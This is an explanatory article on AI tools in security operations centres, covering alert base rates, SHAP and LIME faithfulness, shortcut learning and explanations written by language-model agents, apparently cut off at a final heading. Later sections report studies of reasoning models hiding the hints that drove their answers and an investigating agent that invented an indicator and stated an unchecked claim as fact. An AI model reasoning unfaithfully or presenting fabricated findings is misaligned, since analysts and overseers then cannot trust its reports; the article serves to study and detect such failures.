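# Explainable and auditable AI security tools, and the limits on what they may do

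## What automated security tools do

Automated security tools are programs that monitor an organisation's computers for signs of attack, and some also try to stop attacks. They range from a one-line rule that locks an account after ten wrong passwords to language models that investigate a suspicious sign-in, write up their findings and disconnect a machine from the network. In larger organisations, a security operations centre (SOC) usually runs these tools. The SOC is the team that watches for attacks and responds to them, and its analysts investigate and decide what to do.

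Automated security tools detect threats and respond to them. A mistaken detection mostly wastes an analyst's time, but a mistaken response can stop people from doing their jobs, so AI's mistakes can do more harm as its use spreads from detection to response.

### One alert, from log record to response

Suppose an employee's account signs in from a new country at 02:14 and reads many files on the payroll server. At first this is only a set of log records. The sign-in service logs the time, account, network address and device, and whether the password was correct. The file server adds a record for every file the account opens.

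Software forwards these records to a security information and event management system, or SIEM, which stores them in one place and compares them across sources. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the SIEM as central to a SOC's equipment. Endpoint detection and response software (EDR) runs on each laptop and server, records what programs do there and can cut the machine's network connections. A security orchestration, automation and response system (SOAR) carries out response steps by sending commands to the other systems.

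This chain includes a detector, which is a rule or statistical model that labels activity malicious or benign. For the payroll case, it needs a baseline, a description of how the account normally behaves. *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, a signals intelligence agency, recommends using AI to build baselines for this sort of activity, covering identity, privileged access and remote access. The employee's baseline contains no sign-ins from this country and no bulk reading at two in the morning, so the detector raises an alert, a report that some activity may be an attack.

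Most SOC work starts with an automated alert. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a survey of 444 practitioners for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, asked what triggers a response. Endpoint alerts were the most common answer, at 86%, followed by automated SIEM alerts (78%), reports from users (77%) and evidence that analysts had gone looking for (63%).

A first-tier analyst opens the payroll alert and either closes it or passes it to a second-tier colleague to investigate. (A third tier hunts for attackers whom no alert has exposed, and does forensic work.) To decide, the first-tier analyst needs to know whether the employee is travelling, whether the company's own remote-access service routes traffic through that country, whether the account has used this device before, and whether a pay run is due in the morning. So far, the log records are equally consistent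 with a payroll clerk finishing the month's work from a hotel and a thief using the clerk's password to copy everyone's salary and bank details.

The last step is a response action, a change that a tool makes to stop an attack. Here the tool can do nothing, end the session, disable the account or isolate the server. The actions that stop more of an attack also disrupt more legitimate work if there is no attack. If the tool does nothing, whoever is using the account can keep reading. Ending the session disconnects that person, but a thief who still has the password can try to sign in again. Disabling the account locks out both the thief and the employee, and isolating the server cuts off everyone, including the rest of the payroll department.

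### Four kinds of tool

"AI for the SOC" covers several kinds of tools that differ in what they decide and what they can change. Products often bundle them.

The oldest automated security tools follow fixed rules. An engineer writes a condition and an action, such as ending a session if the account signs in from a new country and opens more than 200 files in ten minutes. A playbook is a longer version that sets out a sequence of steps for the SOAR system to run, such as ending the account's sessions, opening a ticket and messaging the employee's manager. A rule only checks whether its condition holds, and it can change only what its author wrote into it. Anyone who can read the rule can predict what it will do, but an attacker who guesses the file limit can stay under it. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) adds that static rules work poorly when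 workloads and attack methods keep changing.

A statistical detector uses a pattern learned from past records instead of a written condition. It scores each new event by how suspicious it looks, and a threshold that people choose determines which scores produce alerts. The detector can't act on the network unless someone connects its output to a playbook, but it does affect what people look at. Ndichu and colleagues describe alert filters as functions that take an alert's measured features and return either "pass" or "suppress". If such a filter suppresses the payroll alert, the result is the same as if someone in the SOC had decided to do nothing, although nobody there made that decision.

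The third kind is a response policy trained by trial and error, or reinforcement learning. At each step the program receives a description of the network (which machines show alerts, which accounts are active), picks an action and gets a numerical reward. The designers set the rewards, and might subtract points for every machine the attacker controls and fewer points for every machine employees cannot use. Over many simulated attacks, training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward, E[Σ γᵗrₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

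The policy outputs an action, so it can isolate the payroll server without ever labelling the sign-in malicious. It can change anything that its designers' list of actions allows. Its choices depend heavily on the penalty assigned to each outcome. In a single-step example, suppose the penalty is 10 points for a theft and 1 point for an outage, and isolating the server causes an outage but always prevents the theft. The best policy then isolates the server whenever the chance of theft is above one in ten. If the penalty for theft rises to 100 points, the threshold falls to one in a hundred. Ndichu and colleagues describe a more limited use of the same method, in which the program learns from analysts' feedback how to rank alerts and does not change the network.

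The newest kind is the agent, a language model that investigates by calling tools and may propose or take response actions. Lazer and colleagues describe a model that has memory and access to outside software, and that repeatedly plans, acts, looks at the result and revises the plan. They contrast this with classical monitoring, which checks fixed streams of data against fixed thresholds. Given the payroll alert, an agent might query three months of the account's sign-ins, look up the device, check whether other accounts have used the same network address, and then write a summary with a recommendation, without anyone having to specify that sequence in advance.

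An agent decides which records to fetch, how to interpret them, when to stop looking and what to do. The tools and permissions people give it determine what it can change. The worst it can produce with read-only access is a bad report, but the same model with an administrator's credentials can disable every account in the company. A description of how "autonomous" a product is, meaning how much it does before a person steps in, is therefore of little use without a list of its permissions.

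In practice, the different kinds of tools work in sequence. A statistical detector raises the payroll alert, an agent investigates it, and a fixed playbook disables the account. When something goes wrong, the first step is to find out which component chose the action.

### Why most alerts are false

Attacks are rare compared with ordinary activity, and this shapes how a SOC works. An organisation's systems might record 1,000,000 events a day, 100 of them malicious. A very good detector might catch 99% of the malicious events and raise a false alarm on only 0.1% of the benign ones.

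| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious events | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Benign events | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

The analysts receive about 1,100 alerts, of which only 99 (9%) are real, even though the detector labels 99.9% of all events correctly.

The general formula comes from Bayes' rule. If p is the share of events that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then the chance that an alert is real is

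p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f).

With p = 0.0001, the share of alerts that are real depends almost entirely on f. Raising detection from 99% to 100% adds one true alert a day and leaves the share at 9%. To make half of the alerts real, the engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate tenfold, to about 0.01%. Ndichu and colleagues credit the researcher Axelsson with formalising this problem, known as the base-rate fallacy, and consider it a main driver of alert fatigue two decades later.

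Real conditions can be far worse than the example. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from a large SOC where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. This is a single site, and SOCs differ in what they count as an alert, but even a rate a hundred times higher would leave 99% of alerts false.

If an analyst needs ten minutes for each of those 1,100 alerts, the day's queue takes about 183 hours, or 23 full shifts. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, says that enterprises receive upwards of 3,000 alerts a day and that in many organisations nearly half go uninvestigated. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, puts the uninvestigated share at 55%, citing a survey by Dropzone AI, which sells a product meant to address the problem. According to Ndichu and colleagues, analysts who face a steady stream of false alarms write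 blanket suppression rules, skim alerts by severity and rely too heavily on the tool's own severity scores. Each of these habits can cause them to miss a real attack.

This is the case for automating the investigation, and the arithmetic supports it up to a point. Suppose a second check, independent of the first, confirms 90% of the real alerts and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones. About 89 real alerts and 50 false ones remain, so the share that is real rises from 9% to 64%, but the second check misses ten attacks. The improvement also depends on the two checks being independent. A clerk on a trip may log in from a new country, on an unfamiliar network and at an unusual hour. Because the trip explains all three signals, together they are little more evidence of an attack than one alone.

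Automating the response is risky, because a tool that disabled an account on every alert in the example would lock out roughly ten innocent users for every thief.

### How far SOCs use agents

By 2026, SOCs commonly used some form of AI, but AI that acted with little oversight was rare. In Crowley's survey, 79% of respondents used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. A second SANS survey, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), found that 78% of practitioners used AI in their security work. Of those users, 7% called their deployment fully autonomous, which is between 5% and 6% of all respondents. Bromiley works for a security vendor. Both surveys asked about AI in general, so neither gives a reliable count of agents.

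The research firm Gartner has estimated the market penetration of stand-alone SOC agents in 2026 at 1% to 5%, according to Dropzone AI (2026), which sells such agents and has no obvious reason to understate the market. Vendors' surveys give higher figures. Palmer (2026) reports in *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* that the threat-intelligence company Flashpoint found 25% of security teams actively using agentic AI for defence, and Kelly gives Dropzone's own figure for autonomous investigation as 39%. Much of the gap is probably due to differing definitions, since survey respondents can count both an assistant that fetches records and a system that disables accounts as agents.

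### Three violations and three questions

Even if the tool in the payroll case catches the thief, it can do harm in three ways. A safety violation is an action, or a failure to act, that damages the systems or people the tool exists to protect, such as isolating the payroll server on the night of the pay run because a clerk is travelling. A privacy violation is collecting, disclosing or keeping more personal information than the task needs, such as sending the contents of the salary files to an outside AI provider when the file names and times would be enough. A compliance violation is breaking a law, a contract or the organisation's own policy, whatever the outcome, such as disabling the account without the sign-off that company policy requires.

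Suppose the tool disables the account at 02:16. In the morning the employee, the head of security and perhaps a regulator will want to know why the tool did it, whether the organisation can prove what it did, and whether it was allowed to. People often group these questions under "transparency", but answering one may not answer the others. The identity system's log may prove that the command ran at 02:16 without recording the reason. An agent may give a persuasive reason, but if policy reserves that decision for the analyst on call, the tool had no authority to act, even if the visitor really was a thief. Or the tool may have had the authority and a complete log, but locked out a clerk in a hotel because of a score that nobody in the SOC can explain.

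## Explaining the verdict of a statistical detector

In the payroll case, a statistical detector might score the night's activity at 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raise an alert because the score is above the threshold of 0.50. An analyst deciding whether to lock the account will want to know what produced that score, and researchers have developed several ways to explain it.

One way to explain a verdict is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow from input to verdict. The standard example is a small decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. The questions might be whether the country is new and then whether the account opened more than 200 files, and an analyst can retrace those steps. This works only while the tree is small, because few people could follow twenty questions in a row.

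Neural networks and ensembles (models that combine the outputs of many trees) are too large to follow in this way. Engineers instead run a second program that probes the finished model and produces a post-hoc, or after-the-fact, explanation. This is usually a feature attribution, which assigns a share of the score to each feature. Features are the detector's inputs, such as the country or the number of files opened.

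A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the case that would have changed the verdict. For example, if the account had opened its usual number of files, the score would have been 0.35 and there would have been no alert. The analyst can then check whether a pay run explains the unusual number of files. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), a small study with simulated tasks, recommends counterfactuals for experienced analysts. But the changes have to be realistic. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) allows only values that occur in the training data, and its interface reports when it finds no valid counterfactual.

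### What makes an explanation good

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what produced the output. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"; Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2022) calls a closely related property fidelity. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to someone who knows the subject. Stability is how similar the explanations are for nearly identical cases.

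Suppose the payroll detector reacts to the version of the employee's browser, because the attackers in its training data all happened to use an old one. An explanation that lists the new country and the file volume would be plausible, since any analyst would find both suspicious, but it would be unfaithful because the detector did not react to them. An explanation that lists the browser version would be faithful but implausible, and far more useful because it would show that the detector is broken. An explanation would be unstable if opening 901 files instead of 900 moved the country from the top of the list to the bottom. A stable explanation can still be unfaithful, since a method that put the country first every time would be perfectly stable.

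### How SHAP divides a score

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is one of the most widely used attribution methods. It adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features and the payout is the score. For a feature i in a set N of n features, the Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

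S is a group of features that leaves out feature i. v(S) is the detector's average score when the features in S keep their values from this case and the other features take values from ordinary past records. The right-hand bracket is therefore how much adding feature i to S raises the average score. The fraction in front weights the groups so that every order of adding the features counts equally.

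For the payroll alert, take two features and these scores:

| Features that keep the night's values | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 |
| File volume alone | 0.25 |
| New country alone | 0.35 |
| Both | 0.90 |

Two features can be added in only two orders. File volume adds 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20 if it comes first and 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.375. New country adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.65 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.475.

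The two values sum to 0.85, the gap between the case's score of 0.90 and the baseline of 0.05. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Security Enhancement* (Ayan, Rashid and colleagues, 2026), which adds SHAP to an intrusion detector, lists this property as local accuracy, along with two others. Missingness means that an absent feature gets a value of zero, and consistency means that a feature's value cannot fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

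On their own, the two features add 0.20 and 0.30 to the score. When they occur together, they add another 0.35, which SHAP splits evenly between them. An analyst who sees only the resulting values, 0.375 and 0.475, can't tell that most of the suspicion about the files depends on the new country.

The result also depends on which records count as ordinary. Compared with the whole company, 900 files is extraordinary, but compared with payroll clerks at the end of the month, it may be normal. The same detector would then give file volume a much smaller value.

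The other difficulty is computation, because the number of groups grows from four with two features to about 550 billion with 39. General-purpose SHAP software therefore evaluates only a sample of the groups. For models made of decision trees, a version called TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to speed up the calculation.

### How LIME fits a simple model nearby

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many altered copies of the case, runs the detector on each, and fits a simple model to the results. It looks for the simple model g that minimises

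Σ over z of πₓ(z) [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g).

Here f is the detector, x is the case, and each z is an altered copy of x. The weight πₓ(z) is larger for copies closer to x, and Ω(g) penalizes complexity. The simple model g is usually linear, and its coefficients are the explanation.

The four payroll scores show how LIME differs from SHAP. If each changed feature cuts a copy's weight to a quarter, and we ignore the complexity penalty, the best linear fit gives coefficients of 0.48 for file volume and 0.58 for new country. These sum to 1.06, which is more than the score. LIME's coefficients don't have to add up to any particular total, because they estimate how steeply the score changes near this case.

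With only two features, the methods agree on the order of importance, but they can disagree much more when a feature takes many values. Suppose the detector's score rises with the number of files opened up to 200 and then levels off, and the account opened 900 files. If LIME's copies all have roughly 900 files, the small differences in file count don't affect the score, so LIME gives file volume a weight of about zero. SHAP compares the 900 files with the handful that the account opens on an ordinary night, so it attributes a large share of the score to file volume. Both results are correct, but an analyst who sees only the LIME output might conclude that the files had nothing to do with the alert.

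### How the methods perform on security data

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) compared six explanation methods on malware detection and software vulnerability discovery, at a time when few researchers had tried such methods in security. It proposed judging explanations by completeness, efficiency and robustness as well as accuracy, and found large differences between the methods.

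*SoK* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022), a survey of explainable machine learning in security, recommends these criteria as a starting point but notes that such criteria rarely cover usability. Only 14% of the cases it reviewed included a user study.

Nadeem and colleagues also trained an ensemble of decision trees to recognise traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), using summaries of network connections called NetFlows. They then explained 140 of its verdicts with both SHAP and LIME. By their measure, the two methods' top three features differed 25.5% of the time. For one false alarm, SHAP gave the most weight to the state of the connection, while LIME gave that feature almost none.

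LIME assigned very low weights to every feature for nearly all the NetFlows. Nadeem and colleagues interpret this as a sign of low confidence in LIME's local approximation, and warn against the intuitive reading that small changes to a NetFlow would not change its verdict. A small weight may reflect either a flat score or a bad fit, because a straight line fitted to a score that rises and then falls can also have a slope near zero.

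*More Questions than Answers?* (Suh, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that helps analysts check whether a Python file contains machine-learning code. The team added SHAP and LIME to highlight the words that counted for or against the verdict, hoping that two methods would be more convincing than one. But SHAP sometimes marked words as strong support for the verdict while LIME marked the same words as strong evidence against it, and these conflicts confused users. Some analysts also expected the explanations to retrain the classifier and correct its mistakes. These are informal observations from demonstrations, and the classifier was not detecting attacks, but the confusion is plausible because the two methods work so differently.

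Bhusal and colleagues tested nine explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME, on system logs, malware and manipulated images, and found that the methods differed widely on which features mattered. The security experts they consulted judged that the explanations fitted poorly with their own knowledge of attacks.

*Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026) measured the overhead and stability of TreeSHAP on three detectors for attacks on internet-connected devices. To test stability, Tolay slightly changed the traffic measurements, kept only the changes that left the verdict the same and the score nearly the same, and compared the five most important features before and after. An overlap of 1 means that the same five features appeared both times.

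| Detector | False-alarm rate | Time to explain 5,000 verdicts | Mean overlap of top five features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | 0.97% | 5.6 s | 0.87 |
| Random forest (150 trees) | 0.23% | 700.8 s | 0.89 |
| XGBoost (300 smaller trees) | 0.46% | 1.5 s | 0.78 |

The random forest raised the fewest false alarms and had the most stable explanations, but explaining it took about 476 times as long as explaining XGBoost. For XGBoost, a change too small to affect the verdict typically moved one feature out of the top five. The timings come from a single run on one computer, so only the broad differences matter.

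Whether explanations take too long depends on how many events the SOC wants to explain. At the random forest's speed, explaining the 1,100 daily alerts in the earlier example would take under three minutes, and explaining all 1,000,000 daily events would take about 39 hours. A SOC might want to explain more than the alerts because missed attacks don't raise any. On a test set that was half attacks, Tolay found that explaining only the alerts roughly halved the work but covered none of the missed attacks. A policy that covered about 95% of the missed attacks saved only 15% to 23% of the work.

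### Whether an explanation justifies trust

Ayan and colleagues write that SHAP lets security analysts "understand and validate model decisions". The argument behind this kind of claim has three premises:

1. The explanation reports what the detector used.
2. An analyst who reads the explanation can tell a good reason from a bad one.
3. A verdict that rests on good reasons is probably right.

Engineers can test faithfulness directly. Nguyen and colleagues used a deletion test, which replaces the k features that the explanation ranks highest with values from other records and measures how far the score falls:

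Δₖ = p(x) − E[ p(x with its top k features replaced) ].

Here p is the detector's score for its original verdict. In the payroll case, SHAP ranks the new country first, and replacing it lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.25, a fall of 0.65. Replacing file volume instead lowers the score by only 0.55. SHAP's ranking therefore passes, at least for these two features.

A ranking can pass this test and still mislead an analyst about how the detector would respond to a change. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a result about methods that are complete and linear. Complete means that the attributions sum to the gap from the baseline. Linear means that if a model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP is both. For a rich enough class of models, no test that uses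 only such attributions can be sure of beating random guessing about how the score would respond if a feature changed. In their notation,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where sensitivity is the worst-case chance of detecting a behaviour that is present and specificity the worst-case chance of correctly ruling it out. A coin toss achieves equality.

The reason is easiest to see with one feature, because completeness then forces the attribution to equal the score minus the average score. Imagine two detectors that look only at the number of files. Both give 900 files a score of 0.90 and average 0.05 over ordinary nights, so SHAP assigns 0.85 to file volume in each. But at 950 files, one might give a score of 0.95 and the other 0.10, because the nightly backup reads about that many. An analyst who used the attribution to guess how 50 more files would change the score could therefore be badly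 wrong. The proof extends this construction to many features.

This worst-case theorem covers neural networks but exempts simple classes such as linear models. Tree ensembles fall outside its exact conditions because their scores move in steps, although the two file-counting detectors could just as well be step functions. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, none about security, and found that SHAP performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME did much better on some of the tabular data but no better than guessing elsewhere.

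Their remedy is to test the detector directly, by changing the input and running it again. For ten features and a model whose output changes smoothly, they calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would find a small but real dependence more than 90% of the time. That many runs is often practical. Tolay's XGBoost detector, for example, scored 5,000 records in about 4 milliseconds.

Even a faithful explanation helps only if the analyst uses it to catch mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues gave 57 people the same 20 alerts from a detector for attacks on drones. The detector was right about 14 of them and wrong about six. One group saw only the verdicts, another had a dashboard with SHAP values, counterfactuals and other displays, and a third questioned a chatbot. The group with only verdicts judged 62% of the alerts correctly and the dashboard group 74%. Someone who agreed with the detector every time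 would have scored 70%, so the dashboard group's higher score isn't clear evidence that the displays helped people catch the detector's mistakes.

The dashboard also made people worse at resisting the detector's errors. When participants started with the right answer and the detector was wrong, those without explanations kept their answer about 57% of the time, compared with about 29% for those with the dashboard. The groups were small, and the study recruited people for their experience with AI, not with security. Still, much of the gain seems to have come from people agreeing more often with a detector that was usually right. In a SOC where nine alerts in ten are false, agreeing more often would do harm.

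*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people took the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence and did not evaluate its content. Attackers can also manipulate explanations, for example by altering an input so that the verdict stays the same while the stated reasons change.

The last premise fails even with a perfect explanation and a careful analyst. The new country and the file volume are good reasons for suspicion and may be what the detector used, but they fit a travelling clerk as well as a thief. An explanation describes how the detector got from the records to the score, but adds no evidence about who was using the account. If only 9% of a detector's alerts are real, attaching a faithful explanation to each one leaves the figure at 9%.

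### Catching a detector that uses the wrong signal

Explanations are more useful to the engineers who build detectors, because they can reveal shortcut learning. A detector learns a shortcut when it relies on an accident of its training data that separates attacks from ordinary traffic, such as the browser version in the earlier example, instead of on anything attackers have to do. The detector scores well in tests because the test data contain the same accident, and then fails in use.

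Detectors trained on security data are prone to learning shortcuts. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) points out that real network traffic is private, so public datasets often come from small test networks or are synthetic. The paper's program, Trustee, takes a detector and its training data and builds a small decision tree that imitates the detector as closely as possible. An engineer can read the top of the tree to see which signals drive most verdicts. Jacobs and colleagues prefer this to SHAP and LIME because those methods explain one verdict at a time, and the choice of verdicts can mislead. They used Trustee to expose shortcuts and other failures to generalise in published models.

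SHAP can find shortcuts too. In Nadeem and colleagues' botnet experiment, it showed that the detector relied heavily on a connection's start time and on its source port, a number that the operating system usually assigns arbitrarily. To check this, the team took a harmless connection that the detector had rated 65% likely to be malicious and moved its start time back four weeks. The detector then rated it 94% likely to be harmless. It had learned when the researchers recorded their attacks. This is a good use of an imperfect explanation, because the researchers used it to form a suspicion that they then confirmed with a direct test.

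Removing the two features lowered the ensemble's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on malicious and on harmless traffic) from 86.4% to 74.4%. Nadeem and colleagues regard this as an improvement because the lost accuracy was never real. But the change also weakened their case for interpretable models. They had trained a nine-node decision tree that seemed nearly as good as the ensemble, with a balanced accuracy of 83.6%. Without the shortcuts, it fell to 58.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. The tree had seemed competitive largely because even a small tree can easily encode a shortcut. Tolay's single tree stayed close to the ensembles in overall accuracy, but it could be up to twenty questions deep and raised about twice as many false alarms as XGBoost.

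A high importance score needs further testing, because a detector may perform almost as well without the feature. In Tolay's XGBoost detector, the built-in importance ranking concentrated on a single feature called Number. Tolay retrained the detector without it, and the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, fell by about 0.00002. Other features evidently carried the same information, so deleting a suspicious feature may not remove a shortcut.

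Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, found the same difficulty in a dataset of 3.6 million network flows. For six of the seven attack types, 99.5% of the malicious flows came from a single machine. Removing network addresses should have hidden that machine, yet it barely changed the results. Each type of attack had also been recorded in its own time window. When Roy and Minu added timestamps to the behavioural traffic features, one detector's average F1 score rose from 92.6% to 99.3%. They found these problems by auditing the data and retraining the detectors with different features, without SHAP or LIME. The high average had also concealed that, with behavioural features alone, every detector missed every instance of one attack, in which an infected machine quietly contacts its controller through internet name lookups.

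Collecting better data is the more lasting repair. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes a case in which Trustee produced trees with identical top branches for four different detectors, all of which relied on a packet's "time to live", a counter that drops by one at each router. SHAP and LIME also pointed to this counter, but the researchers wanted stronger proof, so they inspected the network. They found that the campus network's flat layout gave almost all the machines generating harmless traffic the same counter value. After they dealt with this, the trees revealed a second shortcut, in a field that records how much data a machine is ready to receive. The researchers changed how they collected the data, and the next trees showed no obvious shortcut. This is encouraging, but shortcuts may remain. Jacobs and colleagues observe that finding one shortcut is enough to show that a detector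 cannot be trusted, but that proving an arbitrary detector has none is still an unsolved problem.

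## Explanations written by language models

An agent writes its own explanation in ordinary sentences, which can be a rationale, reasoning text or an evidence report. The explanation is easier to read than a list of SHAP values, but it is not calculated from the model's workings.

A rationale is the account that a model writes for its reader, usually along with the verdict. For the payroll alert, it might read:

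> This is probably an account takeover. The account signed in from a new country at 02:14 and opened 900 files on the payroll server. The employee had no travel booked.

Reasoning text is the working that many models write out before they answer. Some products display it and others hide it. Here it might read:

> The sign-in came from a new country, on a device with no earlier sign-ins. The count of 900 files is far above the baseline. This could be the pay run, but the ticket is already marked high severity, so I'll go with takeover.

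An evidence report ties each claim to a record that the agent retrieved:

| Claim | Record |
|---|---|
| The account signed in from a new country at 02:14 | Sign-in log, entry 4471 |
| The account had not used this device in three months | Device query, no earlier sign-ins |
| The account opened 900 files | File-server log, 900 entries |
| The employee had no travel booked | None |

No record supports the sentence about travel, because the agent never queried the travel system. The sentence is as fluent as the others, so someone reading the rationale couldn't tell that it was unsupported, but the evidence report has a visible gap. Only the reasoning text mentions that the ticket's severity label helped tip the verdict.

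*GSAR* (2026), a paper on catching unsupported statements by agents, defines a claim as a triple of text, type and evidence. The type describes where the support comes from, and the evidence is a set of references to tool outputs and other recorded items. The set may be empty, so software can flag unsupported claims before an analyst reads the report.

A reference is only useful if it leads to a particular record. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied logs from a simulated banking agent that cited its sources with labels such as "in-3". They removed the table linking labels to records and asked language models which record the agent had cited. In 28 cases the answer depended on the missing table, so the models should have declined to answer. One model named a source in 26 of these cases and was right in 22, but an investigator with the same files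 could not have proved any of those 22 answers. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, existing systems often record sources or tool calls but offer only limited and fragmented support for tracing individual claims.

### Why a plausible rationale can be unfaithful

A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text so far. If the verdict comes first, the rationale is written to fit it. The model need not mention the severity label, even if the label determined the verdict. Reasoning text comes before the answer and can influence it, but it can also omit the real cause. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. An analysis of the model's internals showed that it had worked backwards, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that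 led to 4.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, measured how often this sort of omission happens. Young gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one, such as a professor's supposed opinion, that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer, and in about 30% of these its reasoning text did not acknowledge the hint.

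That figure depends on the scoring method and the hints. A second scoring method put the omissions at about 17%. An earlier study found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time, while Young found 75% for the same model, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. Models least often acknowledged hints that said they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, doing so 35.5% of the time. In a SOC, the nearest equivalent might be a note on the ticket saying that someone closed a similar alert as harmless last month.

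The gap between the reasoning text and the final answer was larger. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in the reasoning text in about 87.5% of cases but in the final answer in only 28.6%. A security operations center that keeps only the final answer may therefore be discarding the more informative text.

None of these questions involved security alerts, and a model's reasoning text may be more faithful in a long investigation than on a multiple-choice question. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning text tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. An agent combining the results of twenty log queries probably needs it.

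Engineers can also test an explanation by changing the input and running the model again, as they can with a detector. In *Would this change your answer*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) investigated a model that misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed two misleading parameters, the error appeared in only 1 of 30, which is good evidence that the names had caused it. In the payroll case, an engineer could delete the severity label and rerun the agent 30 times. Karvonen and colleagues also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none helped predict which edits would change its behaviour.

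### An agent in a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how analysts use an agent's explanations. It draws on fourteen months of fieldwork in the SOC of a large university, where two doctoral researchers joined as first-tier analysts, worked regular shifts and built an agent around the work they were doing. For the last four months, they offered the agent to other analysts with at least six months' experience. Most of the SOC's analysts were students, but they handled the university's real alerts.

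The agent read a ticket, searched the SIEM and other logs, traced network addresses to devices and owners, checked outside reputation services and drafted a report. It ran on the SOC's own hardware, and all its tools were read-only. Analysts chose which tickets to give it and remained responsible for closing them.

At first the drafts presented search results as text. The text was correct, but analysts would not accept it, and one insisted on repeating every query by hand. The researchers then had the software around the model open each source's web page and attach a screenshot. The model could produce only text, so it could not have made up the images. Analysts used the agent on three tickets in the more than four weeks before this change and on 105 in the two months after it. By the last four weeks it was handling 47.9% of the SOC's tickets.

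The timing suggests that screenshots caused the change, although there was no control group. The researchers also kept improving the agent, and analysts learned to write their own standing instructions for it. Analysts generally kept more of the draft in their final reports when it came from their own instructions.

Banstola and colleagues compared the agent's drafts with the final reports on 108 tickets from six analysts, three of whom accounted for 100 of the tickets.

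| Part of the draft | Tickets where the analyst kept it |
|---|---|
| Some or all of the text | 98 (91%) |
| Verdict | 72 (67%) |
| Recommendation | 74 (69%) |

Analysts often used the agent's evidence but made their own decisions. The agent labeled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of these as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same kind of network tunnel, which looks suspicious in isolation but is ordinary at a university where students run their own devices, and the agent had no tool that could provide this context.

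The agent and the analyst reached opposite verdicts on seven tickets, and each time it was the agent that called the activity malicious. The agent was clearly wrong on one. The alert linked to a sample of password-stealing malware as background reading, and the agent reported the sample as if it were on the user's computer. Banstola and colleagues regard the other six as judgement calls. Five depended on how much a clean reputation for a network address should count against a matching attack signature, and in four of those the firewall had already blocked the traffic.

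The agent also invented an indicator, a detail such as an address or domain that points to an attack. While investigating an alert about tunnel domains, it named a subdomain that was in neither the alert nor any search result. The name fitted the expected pattern, and nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding. The analyst learned it was invented only by asking where it had come from. Screenshots help readers verify the claims they accompany, but readers can easily overlook a claim without one.

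The three heaviest users said the agent saved them time, and Banstola and colleagues put the saving at 30% to 50%. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on reuse because nobody had timed the manual work. One analyst closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes with the agent and remembered taking 15 minutes by hand. Another took 20.6 minutes with the agent and estimated that manual work took 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. The measured times include interruptions, which would hide some of the saving, but analysts may also have picked tickets that suited the agent.

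The larger limitation is that nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so the 91% figure measures how useful analysts found the drafts and doesn't establish that the closures were right. The study also covers only one SOC, and its researchers built the tool they evaluated.

### How the presentation affects decisions

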